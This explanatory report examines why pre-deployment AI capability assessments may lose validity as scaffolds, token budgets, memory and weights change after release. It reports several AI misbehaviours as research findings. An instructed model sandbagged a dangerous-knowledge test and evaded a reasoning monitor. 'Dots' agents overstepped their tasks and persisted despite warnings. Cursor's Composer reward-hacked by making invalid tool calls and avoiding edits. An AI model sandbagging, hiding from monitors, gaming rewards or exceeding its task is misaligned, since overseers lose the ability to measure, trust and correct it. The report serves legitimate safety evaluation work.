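# Capability growth after release and the validity of pre-deployment AI assessments

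## What does an assessment made before release say about a model?

In a pre-deployment assessment, a developer tests an artificial intelligence (AI) model before releasing it, sometimes with outside testers, and uses the results to judge the model's risks. Developers of the most capable systems, known as frontier models, test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or automate AI research. They usually publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the release. Testing takes days or weeks, but people then use the model for months or longer. During that time, the developer and its customers keep changing the software around the model, the amount of computing power it uses and sometimes the model itself. How informative the original results remain depends on what the testers measured and what has changed since.

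### The parts of a deployed system

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training sets and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. A developer first trains the model on a huge body of text, then fine-tunes it on a smaller, more selective set of examples so that it follows instructions, writes better code or refuses dangerous requests. Along the way the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints or snapshots, and two checkpoints can have the same product name. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, two checkpoints of its Mythos Preview model. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used the newer one in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. It was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated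 networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. A score labelled only "Mythos Preview" could belong to either checkpoint.

A model's weights on their own only turn text into more text. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that turns them into a working system. It connects the model to tools such as a command line or a web browser, stores notes for it, and feeds the result of each action back in until the task ends. Every step uses inference compute, the computing done while the model works, which testers often count in tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). On their five main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 to 30 million tokens for each attempt at a task, which is ten to a thousand times what published tests usually allow.

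Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance a model can give. They try different prompts, build better scaffolds, and allow more tokens or attempts. They also often use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse, because a refusal would otherwise look like an inability.

### From receiving a model to deciding on release

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes how a government institute assesses a model before release. Testers receive the model from its developer, run a suite of tests and write a report on its capabilities and risks. Whether the model is released to users then depends on the report. The paper adds, in a sceptical aside, that developers do not really care about such reports.

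The most detailed description of industry practice is *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Its members first work with specialists to identify how a catastrophe might happen, and decide in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards. They then test for those capabilities in one of three ways. The quickest, which takes days, is to compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A more demanding method is to test for a specific skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. This takes up to a couple of weeks, or longer if the early results are worrying. The most realistic method is to simulate a large part of an attack, with novices working through it with and without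 the model's help. This costs so much that the Forum doubts whether developers can do it for every model. Most developers keep the people who assess a model separate from those who build it, and a designated decision-maker weighs the findings and takes formal responsibility for the remaining risk.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) shows how much judgment goes into the last step. Anthropic asked, among other things, whether the model could stand in for the few specialists whose knowledge is needed to make new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, a need that is now the main obstacle to making them. It considered Opus 5 no more capable than Mythos 5, so it ran only automated tests, with no human-participant trials. In one test, the model received RNA sequences with measured scores, predicted the scores of other sequences and designed new ones to score as high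 as possible. It had two hours of tool use and one million tokens. On both parts, the model's average beat the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people who had spent up to three hours on the same task.

Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 5 stayed below the threshold. Part of its evidence was a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to run a protein-design campaign. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early snapshot of Opus 5 ran twice, at different effort settings; it delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other, because it got stuck checking its own work. Three runs are weak evidence, and Anthropic concedes that it has not done the experiment at scale. Better software around the model may also fix the fault. The Frontier Model Forum asks assessors to separate easily fixable problems, such as poor prompting, from real limits of capability,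 and it is hard to tell which kind a checking loop is.

### Three assumptions

An assessment describes a model as it was during testing. Anyone who uses it to describe the system in use six months later assumes that the developer still serves the model the testers had, that the testers came near its best performance, and that tools and computing budgets are the same as in the tests.

The four-step procedure works only if the model tested is the same as the model on the market, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. Even on release day, the match is only approximate. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing a model "the same as or very similar to" the one that ships. Some developers are trying to assess a similar snapshot and then use automated metrics to confirm that later changes stay within bounds, but the Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable. Anthropic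 ran its biological tests on several snapshots and on a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score for each test. This is cautious, but a published score may come from a version that nobody outside the company uses. After release, developers can also change a model without telling users.

It is harder to check whether testers came near the model's best performance, because nobody knows that performance independently of such tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires tests with the best scaffolds available at the time but still treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out more from the company's latest flagship model than its testers saw. The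 UK AI Security Institute, which examined how easily people can monitor Astra's reasoning, did not have time to complete the part of its tests in which the model acts with tools. Anthropic describes getting the most scientific help out of a model as "challenging and error-prone" even for experienced researchers.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately failed, compared with nearly all for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment is not evidence that Astra sandbags unprompted, but OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did.

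When test results are lower bounds, the judgment that a model is not dangerous depends far more on the quality of elicitation than the judgment that it is dangerous. If a model has written a working exploit, no later improvement in method will overturn that finding. OpenAI placed Astra at "Critical", the higher of its two risk levels, for cybersecurity on evidence of this sort. A failure shows only that the model failed in that set-up. Astra stayed below "Critical" in biology because it missed the threshold on four tests, one of them by a modest distance. On that test, it scored 0.528 at predicting which variants of a viral shell would assemble correctly, against a provisional threshold of 0.600.

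The third assumption concerns what happens after the test, and even perfect elicitation on the day would not guarantee that it holds. The Frontier Model Forum observes that methods of getting more out of a model often improve quickly after its public release, so a capability that could not be elicited at launch may be accessible a few months later. It advises developers to leave a buffer for this or to treat a result as valid for a limited time. Larger token budgets matter for the same reason. McFadyen and colleagues found that performance on several benchmarks kept rising well past the usual token limits, and that newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore underestimate the capabilities of new models more than it did those of older ones.

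### One point in a larger space

A compact notation helps to keep these changes apart. Let *C* be a system's capability on some kind of task. It depends on the weights *w*, the scaffold *s*, the inference budget *b* and the stored experience *m*, which is whatever notes, memories or saved procedures the system keeps from past use. At time *t* after release

*Cₜ* = *C*(*wₜ*, *sₜ*, *bₜ*, *mₜ*),

and an assessment made at time 0 measures a single point, (*w₀*, *s₀*, *b₀*, *m₀*). The assumption of sameness is then *wₜ* = *w₀*. Good elicitation means that *C*(*w₀*, *s₀*, *b₀*, *m₀*) lies close to the highest value that anyone could have reached with those weights at the time. Stable conditions mean that *s*, *b* and *m* stay near their starting values.

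The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative invented a coding assistant, CodeBot, to show what happens when the weights change. The same assistant can illustrate the other three parts, with made-up figures:

| Part | CodeBot in the test | CodeBot six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (*w*) | The checkpoint that the testers received | A newly fine-tuned checkpoint, or weights that have shifted through training on users' corrections |
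| Scaffold (*s*) | Opens one file and proposes an edit | Searches the whole project, runs the tests and passes subtasks to other copies of the model |
| Inference budget (*b*) | 1 million tokens per task | 20 million tokens per task |
| Stored experience (*m*) | Empty | Notes on the team's conventions and on repairs that worked before |

Several parts of a system can change at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced both the model of that name and a scaffold update to make Codex, the company's coding agent, faster at operating a computer. A Codex user who noticed an improvement that week could not have told how much of it came from the new weights.

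The parts also interact. A large token budget is useless if the scaffold cannot support a long task, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. McFadyen and colleagues had the model summarise its earlier steps whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, so that it could continue. The Opus 5 runs in which the model got stuck checking its own work suggest that a larger budget does not always help.

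Anthropic measured a second point for its RNA task by giving each model eight graded reports of earlier attempts by Mythos Preview and raising the limits to 24 hours and two million tokens. Opus 5, which had roughly matched or beaten Mythos 5 under the original conditions, now fell slightly behind it on all measures but one. So even the ranking of two models can depend on the point at which testers compare them. Because *b* and *m* rose together, the comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

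### Two distinctions

CodeBot can retain something from its use in two ways. It may write a note that a certain library causes errors and look the note up next time. This is stored experience, in which *m* grows while *w* stays fixed. Or the developer may train the model on users' corrections, which changes *w* and is weight learning from use. The two are easy to confuse because, in either case, users may notice only that CodeBot has stopped making a mistake. But the difference is large for an assessor. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an operator can delete a harmful document from a system's memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. New training can also overwrite old training, including the part that taught the model to refuse. The Initiative holds that continual learning of this kind, in which the weights keep updating during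 use, has not yet arrived at scale in frontier models.

Capability, what a system can do, also needs to be distinguished from behaviour, what it tends to do. Astra scored 63.33% on a 60-question test of hands-on biological knowledge, well under the experts' 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90.00%. The lower score reflects both knowledge and willingness to answer, while the higher one is a deliberately generous upper limit on knowledge. Capability and behaviour can change independently. In the Oxford scenarios, CodeBot gains capability by learning attack techniques from the security researchers it serves. Separately, it learns that people who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, so it refuses less often without gaining any skill.

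OpenAI gave Astra a new scaffold on 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after the model's release, when it launched "dots", always-on agents with their own cloud computer and browser and a time budget that guides how long they work. OpenAI reran a selection of its behaviour tests under simulated budgets from four minutes to a year. The length of the budget made little difference, with Astra persisting despite a warning in 15 to 17% of runs throughout. In a new test of long sequences of work, the share of samples in which a dot moderately overstepped its task rose from 8.6% to 19.7% when the number of tasks between the first and the last increased from five to ten.

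For biological and cyber capability, OpenAI referred readers to its already published results for Astra and described dots as built on existing model and agent capabilities. This matters little for cybersecurity, because Astra was already rated Critical. Astra was rated one level lower in biology, and that rating holds for dots only if the new scaffold and longer working time don't add enough capability to push the same weights over the Critical threshold.

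## How much better can an unchanged model get after release?

A model can become much more capable after release even if its weights *w* stay fixed at *w₀*. Its developer, its customers and independent programmers can change the scaffold *s*, for example by adding tools or writing better prompts. They can also raise the inference budget *b* by letting the model try a problem several times or work for longer. Depending on the task, the gain ranges from nothing to a tenfold higher score. Some gains come from techniques invented after release, and others from techniques that were already available but that the testers did not use.

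### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic estimate of such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed techniques that other researchers had published, called them post-training enhancements, and sorted them into five types. Tool enhancements teach a model to use tools such as a calculator or a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the text the model receives, for example by asking it to reason step by step (chain of thought). Scaffolding enhancements are programs that organise the model's work, such as an agent that divides a task among several copies of the model. With solution-choice enhancements, the model produces many answers and a procedure picks one. Data enhancements improve the examples on which developers fine-tune the model.

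Researchers test these techniques on different benchmarks, and ten extra points on a mathematics test may mean more, or less, than ten extra points on a knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each gain into training compute, because models generally become more capable in a fairly regular way as developers spend more computing power on training them. They define the compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

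1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p′* of a model trained with the same compute *C*, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute *C′* that a model would need to reach *p′* without the enhancement.
4. Divide the two amounts of compute. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much on that benchmark as five times the training compute would have.

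Training a series of models to find *C′* is expensive, so Davidson and colleagues mostly looked for a small model with the enhancement that beat a larger model without it. One example is Toolformer, which has 6.7 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Its developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, it beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no tools. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and Toolformer about 1.5 × 10²², a ratio of roughly 20. Since GPT-3 lost, a model without tools would have needed even more compute to match Toolformer, so the gain is "more than 20". On other question-answering benchmarks, Toolformer beat a model with about seven times its training compute.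 It showed no significant improvement in translation, even with a translation system, so its gain there was 1.

Fine-tuning changed Toolformer's weights, so it doesn't count as an unchanged model. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Davidson and colleagues list this one-time training compute for each enhancement, and a figure above zero means the enhancement required some training. The figure is zero for prompting and most of the scaffolds. Verification is a mixed case, because researchers fine-tune a copy of the model to rate answers while the original model writes them.

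| Enhancement | Type | Weights | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting (solved examples in the prompt) | Prompting | Unchanged | About 2 on two benchmarks, more than 26 on another | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | Prompting | Unchanged | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Scaffolding | Unchanged | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | About 80 |
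| Verification | Solution choice | A fine-tuned copy rates 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 |
| Toolformer | Tools | Fine-tuned | From 1 to more than 20 | 1 |
| WebGPT, which uses a web browser | Tools | Fine-tuned | More than 13 on a question-answering benchmark | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Data | Fine-tuned | About 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | 1 |

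Techniques that leave the weights unchanged require more compute every time the model is used, whereas fine-tuning mostly requires a small amount once. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute and sometimes less than 0.01%, though fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers took about 10%. These figures exclude human labour. Across the survey, most enhancements improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Few organisations could afford to train GPT-4, which used about $50 million of computing power, but almost anyone with access to it could write a better prompt or scaffold. A developer therefore cannot know in advance everything that other people will add to its model.

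### How far the estimates can be trusted

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They took their figures from the papers that introduced the techniques, and those researchers had reason to choose benchmarks on which their methods did well. Although many of the estimates are lower bounds, they can still be too high. For chain of thought, the comparison relied on a large Google model that had received too little training for its size. A better-trained large model would have been harder to beat, so the gain would have been smaller. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with more recent models, the gains were smaller.

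Davidson and colleagues also sometimes had to extrapolate. If multiplying training compute by *k* adds *d* points to a benchmark score, and an enhancement adds *g* points, then the compute-equivalent gain is roughly *k* to the power *g*/*d*. On one question-answering benchmark, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with about ten times the training compute. The LATS agent scored 39 points higher than an earlier agent, so its estimated gain is 10 to the power 39/15, or about 400. If GPT-4 had scored 20 points higher instead of 15, the estimate would be about 90. They call the estimate very uncertain because it rests on only two data points.

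The measure cannot be applied when extra training does not help. A language model without a scaffold cannot run code or browse the web however much training it receives, so no value of *C′* would make it match an agent that can. Many of the most important scaffolds add abilities that training cannot. Most enhancements also help only with certain tasks. A calculator that gives a model a gain of 20 in arithmetic does not make it as good overall as a model with 20 times the training compute.

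The survey also left open what happens when people combine several techniques. Two enhancements with gains of 10 each would have a combined gain of 100 if their effects multiplied, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that the returns diminish when both help with the same task. Eli and Joel, two researchers contributing to risk assessments at SaferAI, later tried to estimate how quickly such gains grow. They concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that the question needed experiments, especially on how well techniques combine and on tasks relevant to dangerous capabilities.

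### The same model in different scaffolds

An early direct comparison comes from SWE-bench, an October 2023 benchmark that gives a model a project's code and a description of a real software problem. The model has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, with an early scaffold that looked up text for the model to read, and 28.3% with a scaffold called CodeR. OpenAI took both figures from the benchmark's public leaderboard and identifies the model only as GPT-4, so the comparison assumes that both results came from the same checkpoint.

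In 2024, OpenAI asked 93 software developers to check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Based on their reviews, it rejected 68.3% of the tasks for vague instructions, unfair tests or other faults. It then selected 500 sound tasks and called them SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best result rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one, partly because the remaining tasks were easier and partly because OpenAI had removed impossible ones. So a score can double without any change to the model or gain in its capability.

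SWE-bench Verified then became the industry's standard coding test until OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Every leading model it tested could also reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory, because developers had trained on public code that contained them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

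These faults make the GPT-4 scores less reliable as measures of skill, but they affect the comparison between scaffolds less. An unfair test rejects good work from either scaffold, and anything GPT-4 had memorised was available to it in both runs. The tenfold difference should not be applied to newer models, though. In July 2025, the maintainers of SWE-bench announced that a scaffold of 100 lines of code had scored 65% on the Verified set, presumably with a much stronger model than GPT-4. An elaborate scaffold may matter less once a model can do more of the work itself.

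Results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a scaffold can still make a large difference to the strongest models. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. A model has to explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and then win, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

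The two scaffolds differ mainly in memory. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses conversations that grow too long (compaction). Unlike the prompts and agents in the 2023 survey, the Provider Adapter improved the result without making the model more expensive to run. It cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the Standard harness. Where both harnesses solved the same game at the same reasoning setting, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens in total.

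Reasoning settings do not explain the gap between Astra's top scores, although those scores came at different settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At the low setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% using the Provider Adapter. A tester who tried every reasoning setting with the Standard harness would have seen no score above 62.7%.

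OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest parts of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in explaining away the low score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the explanation.

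According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness makes models comparable by giving them all the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them. The Provider Adapter score is usually more relevant for judging what a released product can do, because OpenAI uses the same features in ChatGPT and Codex.

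Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. TNW had itself published the comparison without explaining that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scores 62.7%, about 55 points above Sol. Changing Astra's harness adds another 37 points. TNW's headline overstates the harness's contribution, since the new model accounts for more of the gain.

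### Longer work and repeated attempts

A scaffold can also stay the same while the model gets more tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied this with a cyber range called The Last Ones. It simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget, so that approximately

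steps completed = *α* + *β* log₁₀ *b*,

where *α* and *β* depend on the model. Each tenfold increase in tokens therefore adds about the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this gain.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps of the cyber range with 10 million tokens. With up to 100 million, it averaged 16, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts. Its average was still rising at the token limit, but McFadyen and colleagues found that a newer checkpoint levelled off within the same budget. AISI cautions that the range is easier to attack than many real networks, because it has no active defenders and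 the model isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm.

Small token budgets especially understate what models can do on long tasks, because a limit that is enough for short tasks stops models before they finish the longest ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the tokens models need with the time skilled people need for the same work. A task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task that one recent model could complete 80% of the time rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

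In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, larger token budgets helped much less consistently outside cybersecurity. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points, though the test used only 12 problems and the gain differed widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large budget added just 0.3 points, and on a test of medical conversations, a vastly larger budget made almost no difference.

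To decide whether a model had levelled off, they calculated the slope at the end of each curve. If *y*(*b*) is the score at budget *b* and *B* is the largest budget tested, the slope is

*g* = [*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

which gives the number of points that another tenfold increase would add if the trend continued. They treated anything below one point as flat. By this standard, all ten models that attempted a set of shorter cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, while all six that took the medical test had levelled off within its usual budget.

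A user can also divide tokens among several attempts instead of using them all on one long one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that solves a task 5% of the time would then have a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it again. The user also has to recognise the right answer, which may be easy for programming or an attack on a computer system, where they can check whether the code runs, but is the hard part for many other questions.

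McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it was not. In the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks when the researchers counted only the first or last answer, which is closer to ordinary use. The gains are therefore most reliable when the model or its user can check the work.

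### Could better testing capture these gains before release?

Someone who trusts pre-deployment assessment could object that none of this is growth after release. If testers had used the best scaffold and a large budget, they would have recorded the higher score at the start. Whether this is right depends on when the better technique became available. Let *M* be the score that testers measured, *K₀* the best score that anyone could have reached on release day with the techniques known then, and *Kₜ* the best score that anyone can reach with the same weights at a later time *t*. The total increase is

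*Kₜ* − *M* = (*K₀* − *M*) + (*Kₜ* − *K₀*).

Better testing can shrink *K₀* − *M*, the elicitation gap. It cannot reduce *Kₜ* − *K₀*, which comes from techniques that people develop afterwards.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 fit the objection well. Both harnesses existed when ARC Prize tested the model, and OpenAI had already described the important settings in July. A developer that tested its model in its product's configuration would have found the higher score. ARC Prize reasonably used a plainer interface to compare models from different companies, but a risk assessor who saw only the Standard score would have underestimated the product.

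The gains from larger token budgets were also mostly available at release, because anyone could have bought the extra tokens that day. A single run is also affordable. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and is trying to find the smallest budget at which a test is informative.

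GPT-4's improvement on SWE-bench Lite, by contrast, relied on CodeR, which did not exist when the model came out in March 2023. SWE-bench itself followed in October, and CodeR came later still, so even a tester who used every technique known at GPT-4's release could not have included it. Davidson and colleagues think some methods, such as taking the most common of many answers, may have little room left for improvement, but they expect people to keep finding better agents, tools and prompts. Larger models often benefit more from such methods than smaller ones. Nobody has established a ceiling on the total gain, so Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer below the level that developers judge dangerous.

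Even the part that testers could capture in principle is hard to capture completely. One run may cost $10, but a reliable estimate takes many tasks with several runs each, and AISI finds that on hard tasks each further improvement needs exponentially more tokens. A week-long task that takes billions of tokens may not fit into the days or weeks before a release. Testers can look for the point where more tokens stop improving performance, but that result applies only to the scaffold they used. McFadyen and colleagues warn that weak gains in their tests do not rule out larger gains with different tools or a different way of allocating tokens.

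Cost also affects who can use a capability. A wealthy attacker can pay for the largest useful budget as soon as a model comes out, so a test at a small budget underestimates that threat. People with less money gain the same capability later, as token prices fall, even if nobody changes the model or its scaffold.

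## Do released systems learn from being used?

The gains described so far came from people who rewrote the software around a model or paid for more computing. A system can also improve through use. Its developer may save users' conversations and train a later version on them, or may shorten that process to a few hours and replace the model several times a day. The developer may also leave the weights unchanged and let the system keep notes on past work. Companies do all of these things, but in late 2026 the leading general-purpose models still appear to have fixed weights between releases.

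### Retraining in batches

Praising a chatbot does not change its weights. Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers use large batches of feedback to adjust a model before release, then freeze its weights. Claude can seem to remember a user because software has stored information from earlier chats in a separate database that the model can access.

Feedback can still change the weights later if the developer saves it and trains on it. OpenAI did this for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, using ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. The weights *w* stay at *w₀* for weeks or months and then jump to a new value. Each jump produces a new checkpoint, which the developer can test before anyone uses it.

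The delay also protects the model. Transformer points out that if every piece of feedback changed the weights immediately, malicious users could easily make a model racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training after enough updates. A developer that collects data in batches has time to remove bad data before training on it.

Developers can update a model by continuing to train it from its existing weights and mixing in some of the old data. Transformer's article mentions this workaround but overstates the work of retraining, describing it as teaching a model everything it already knew plus the new material. Either way, people have to run the process. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) treat this as a basic weakness of current AI in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their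 own*, they object that all of a model's learning happens before deployment, and that engineers have to collect new data and rebuild the model when it fails in new conditions.

When a new version is better, outsiders usually cannot tell how much of the improvement came from users' conversations, because the developer may also have changed the other training data, the training method and the amount of compute.

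Some companies now sell retraining as a service. Inc. Russia describes Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, whose customers take an openly available model and connect Trajectory's platform to the applications they use at work. The platform collects data on the model's performance and automatically retrains the model. Customers include Nvidia and Harvey, a legal technology company that uses the platform to teach models the finer points of contract analysis. Trajectory's founders say that people keep control of the training. If many customers do this, a single released model will become many different models with weights that the original developer never tested.

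### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, which can run on the company's own model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer on live use. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Coding models usually do this training in simulated projects. A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but it is much harder to imitate the programmer, who gives instructions and reacts to the results. Cursor therefore uses real programmers, as it had already done for Tab, another of its models.

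Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users and collects billions of tokens from their interactions with it.
2. Its software turns users' responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how all the weights should change in light of those rewards, and changes them.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to see whether it has become significantly worse at anything.
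5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and the next cycle can begin.

The whole cycle takes about five hours at its fastest. At that pace, Cursor could release about 67 checkpoints in two weeks, which is roughly how long the Frontier Model Forum expects a test of one dangerous skill to take. Cursor does not say how many checkpoints it has released. The tests in step 4 look for lost ability, and Cursor describes no test for whether the model has gained a dangerous ability, which a risk assessor would want to know.

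Cursor updates the model quickly so that the model in training is the same one that produced the data, which researchers call on-policy training. If an update took weeks, the rewards would be based on an older model's behavior, and training would be more likely to reinforce a behavior past the point where it helped. Even with fresh data, the rewards are noisy, so Cursor needs very large batches to make progress, and a product with few users could not easily copy the method.

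Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the time users wait for a response) fell by 10.3%.

These gains are modest and hard to interpret. Jackson and colleagues do not report how many people took part, how long the test lasted or how large the margins of error were. They also do not say whether the percentages are relative. If 10% of users had previously sent a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13% would leave 9.7%, while a fall of 3.13 percentage points would leave 6.9%. Cursor sells Composer, and nobody outside the company has the data to check the figures.

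Even if the figures are exact, they measure how useful people found Composer, not how difficult a task it can complete. An edit may survive because it is correct or because the user never looked at it closely, and users may complain less because they wait less. The test is good evidence that training on live use can change a product within days, but weak evidence that such training makes a model much more capable.

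### What Composer learned by accident

Cursor also reports two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. Both began with a gap in how Cursor calculated rewards.

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples were never penalized. Training made ordinary failed attempts less likely, and since the probabilities of all responses add up to one, the responses that carried no penalty became more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

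In the other case, part of the reward depended on the code that Composer wrote, so Composer could avoid being penalized for its code by not writing any. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never favored an edit over another question. The share of responses that contained edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

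Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work isn't done, so every hack serves as a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. But in both of Cursor's cases, the hack was possible because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Cursor found the fall in edits because it was tracking them. It could more easily miss a change that it did not measure and that users did not mind.

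Composer could already ask questions and send broken calls, so in both cases training changed only how often it did each. An assessment of its behaviour could therefore have gone out of date within days, even if its capability had stayed the same.

Cursor plans to extend the method to longer tasks, where users may return only every few hours. Feedback would be less frequent but clearer, because users would be judging finished work. The company is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work.

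### Notes instead of new weights

A system can also learn from use by storing experience, so *m* grows while *w* stays fixed. Chatbots that look up earlier conversations are a simple example. Anthropic's Dreaming feature for Claude Managed Agents goes further. According to PaperAgent's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI Are Adding 'Dreaming' to Their LLMs*, the agents review their history after a session, and the feature raised the share of tasks they completed for Harvey.

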